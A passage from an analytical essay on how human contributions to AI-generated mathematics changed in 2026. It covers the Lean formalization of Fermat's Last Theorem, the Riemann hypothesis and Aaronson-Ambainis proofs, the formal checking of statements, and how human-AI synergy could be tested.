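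People did very little during the run. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics or code. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, occasionally sent instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually checked that each other's statements were true before trying to prove them. They also corrected each other's plans. For example, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but on the fourth day another agent noticed that it depended on a theorem estimated at months of work.

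On the sixth day, a human reviewer said that one finished part of the proof followed a different argument from the one people usually cite. Claude reread the statements and agreed. The remark gave a better description of the proof but didn't change the proof itself.

People contributed much more before the run. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind it. Prove2Me keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so each agent can see what to prove next. People directed the agents through the design of this tool instead of through instructions.

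The agents also relied on earlier human work, following a published simplification of Wiles's proof and adapting 106 files from two older projects. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalization can now do. His view is fair because the main ideas were already in print, so the case is better evidence about labour than about finding new ideas.

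### Who had the new ideas

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, required a new proof. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof by the third day of a run. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them.

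Before AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, people had stated it, shown why it mattered and developed some of the ideas that the proof extends. PSI's staff also built the research system, but in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he doesn't know how much that system added to the model. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof themselves given some more years. If so, the AI's advantage here was mainly speed.

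On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, and they had a version of the proof in Lean the next day. The key was a newly constructed differential equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI contacted outside experts only after it had both versions of the full proof, so those experts could not have helped find it.

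The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, involved far more human steering. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found it with Claude and announced it on November 20. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

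Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert work with Claude and OpenAI's release of more than 370 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. A person therefore did a great deal of the work on the most famous problem on the list. The hardest problems may still need a human guide, or Alpöge may simply have chosen to work that way. He is also an expert in the field, so his success is weak evidence of what someone with much less skill could add.

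In physics, Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked with GPT-6 Astra to turn an idea for defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid into a detailed proof. OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* calls the result a candidate definition. A proof can show that such a definition has certain properties, but physicists still have to judge whether it is the definition they want.

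### Where the human share fell

People's contribution has shrunk most clearly in translating problems into a form that a computer can check. Margondai and colleagues describe two attempts by Google DeepMind at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024, its systems scored 28 of 42 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into such a form. In 2025, its Gemini Deep Think model read the problems in ordinary language and scored 35 within the contest's time limit. The startup Axiom (2026) reports that by February 2026 its system had itself written the formal statement of a research conjecture and then proved it.

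People also did more of the mathematics in 2025. Terence Tao, for example, used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, a kind of point set in finite geometry. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions. Tao then drew on that construction and a conversation with Gemini Deep Think to prove a general result for three or more dimensions.

The fall is easiest to measure in large formalization projects. A Chinese team led from Tsinghua University worked on formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. 韩's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026) compares the team's progress with an earlier project by people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff and agents later formalized the whole classification, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

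| Project | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem, one step in the classification | 6 years | 15 people formalized it |
| The same theorem and three others, 2026 | 7 months | Judged passages that the AI system flagged as doubtful |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | 11 days | Stated the goal and suggested priorities |
| The whole classification, October 2026 | 24 days | Supplied a plan and directed dozens of agents |

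By November, Anthropic could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The table is a rough guide because the projects differ in size and in how much earlier code they could use, but those differences can't explain all of the change.

People did some of the work on Axiom's project. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics, and say they gave the agents the initial plan. But 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) credits the AI system with dividing the proof into its 108 milestones, so it is unclear who did most of the planning.

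Experts also helped repair the original proof. The agents' work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, the most serious in a part called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A 1986 argument relied on a claim that fails for one particular group. According to 虎嗅网, Axiom then worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon and filled the gap with a new theorem, based on a theory that Solomon had published in 1976. The experts may have suggested that theory, but an AI system that had read the literature might also have found it, and nobody tried the repair without the experts.

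### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean now does much of the checking that mathematicians used to do. Its core is a small program, the *kernel*, which tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so no one has to read 13 million lines to trust the result. However, the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended.

Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally requires the exponent to be both above 2 and below 2. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof. Real mistakes are usually harder to see because they are in the definitions. For instance, Lean's ordinary subtraction for natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0, so a formula copied from a paper can mean something different in the code.

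Buzzard has proposed four questions for any Lean proof, which Torres summarises:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

A computer can answer the second and third. The fourth is a real concern, since Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1, that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. Separately written checkers reduce this risk, and Anthropic used two external ones on its own Fermat proof.

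The question about meaning needs a person, or at least something a person has already approved. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that Claude's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities used the same kind of check to certify that his code proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Both checks rely on people having already written and read Mathlib's statements.

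This is much less work than checking a proof, because readers need to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The amount of work depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line using only basic arithmetic. Stating the classification of finite simple groups requires defining 16 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, besides two simpler families, and a mistake in any of these definitions could change the theorem's meaning. A conjecture about a new concept may have no trusted formal statement.

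AI systems can help here too. Claude's agents caught several false statements during the Fermat run. But a false statement is easier to catch than a true one that differs slightly from what someone meant. The Tsinghua team names faithfulness to the original texts as one of its four main difficulties. Lean makes finding a proof a search task, but choosing the statement still takes judgement.

### Reading the proofs afterwards

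About a third of the results that OpenAI released on October 6 came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine. Human checking had been even more important earlier in the year. In *First Proof*, a challenge of ten research problems set by experts, the answers were "hard to establish without expert review", according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*. OpenAI also reports that when a model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry in May, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

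A Lean proof doesn't explain the ideas behind a result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one AI-written paper elaborates on routine material but introduces its central idea deep in the text without comment. He had to identify that idea himself, and the Lean proof didn't help him understand it. Alpöge released no paper for the Riemann hypothesis because the written versions were more than 250,000 pages long.

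Experts are still needed to see what is new in a proof and what it owes to earlier work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood says she and her colleagues recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the AI had not credited. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August wrote a shorter exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Aaronson cites their understanding, along with the Lean certificate, as a reason to believe the result.

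AI models are starting to do this work too. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on an AI-generated proof of a conjecture she had worked on for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, so she had Astra extract the claims she needed. In November, readers also used AI models to check a human's 940-page draft proof about the Riemann hypothesis, and they reported problems within hours of its release.

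### Wishes, private knowledge and authority

Yuen needed years of training to find the central idea in a badly written paper. Other contributions would be just as valuable from someone with no mathematical skill. In these, people say what they want, share what only they know, or make decisions they have the authority to make.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, involved all of these. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on September 1, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set a new model to work on the remaining problems. About 10,000 agents then showed, at a cost of millions of dollars, that solutions of the equations can break down.

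The researchers wanted these problems solved and could spend the money. They had also heard a rumour, which a model could not have worked out for itself. The rumour may have helped simply by suggesting that such problems were within reach. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was doing related work with Alpöge, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had also learned of a promising direction from them. If so, the tip would have been useful even if the person who passed it on did not understand the mathematics.

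Authority matters most after a problem has been solved. OpenAI released its October 6 results on the recommendation of an advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and described asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. The experts recommended different release plans for different results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI also argued that claiming human authorship for a fully AI-generated proof would be misleading.

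People can still make these contributions as the gap in ability grows, but the contributions may take little time and may not improve the answer. Someone can state a wish once, and private knowledge stops being private after the AI has heard it. A person with authority can also make a good result worse. Using authority well often takes expertise, which is presumably why OpenAI consulted leading mathematicians instead of members of the public.

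A test of synergy can also miss these contributions. If a researcher chooses a more important problem, the team may solve only as many problems as the AI would have alone, yet produce something people value much more. A benchmark with a fixed list of questions can't measure this, because its designers have already chosen the problems.

### Two readings and a missing comparison

On one reading of the record, people now add almost nothing to solving a well-defined problem. The Fermat run and OpenAI's single-prompt results support this reading. Even the prompts may contain little mathematics. In Scientific American, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that one successful prompt consisted mostly of instructions to make the model put in enough effort. It also included an instruction to use up to 64 agents in parallel.

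The other reading is that people's judgement still matters wherever the work is hard to check. Margondai and colleagues argue that people should move towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing AI. They found AI strongest on bounded tasks with clear standards, and people stronger on long or unfamiliar ones. In one comparison they cite, AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours.

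AI agents completed a proof in 11 days, which weakens the argument that people can contribute to a task because it is long. But the agents had a reliable check on every step, so their success doesn't show that they could work as well for that long without one. Whether work can be checked now seems a better guide than its length to where people can contribute. That leaves people to choose the problem, establish what the statement means and explain the result, although AI already helps with the last two.

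These case reports don't properly test either reading because they lack a run without the people, whereas the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis measured the AI alone. Alpöge's guidance came before a successful proof, but Claude might have succeeded without it, or with another person's guidance. The single-prompt results don't show that guidance is useless, since an expert might have rescued some of the failed attempts. Published cases also omit most failures, so they don't show how often either approach works.

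Agents that had been failing began to succeed when Anthropic switched to Prove2Me. This is the closest thing to a comparison, and it suggests that a human-designed way of organising the work mattered more than Peng's occasional instructions. But the later agents could reuse some of the earlier work, and a model might have designed a similar platform if asked.

A better test would take a large set of open problems and give the AI expert guidance on a randomly chosen half and extra computation costing as much as the experts' time on the other half. Suppose the AI solved 10% of the problems without guidance and 15% with it. Researchers would need nearly 700 problems in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The total would be almost four times the number of problems OpenAI released in October.
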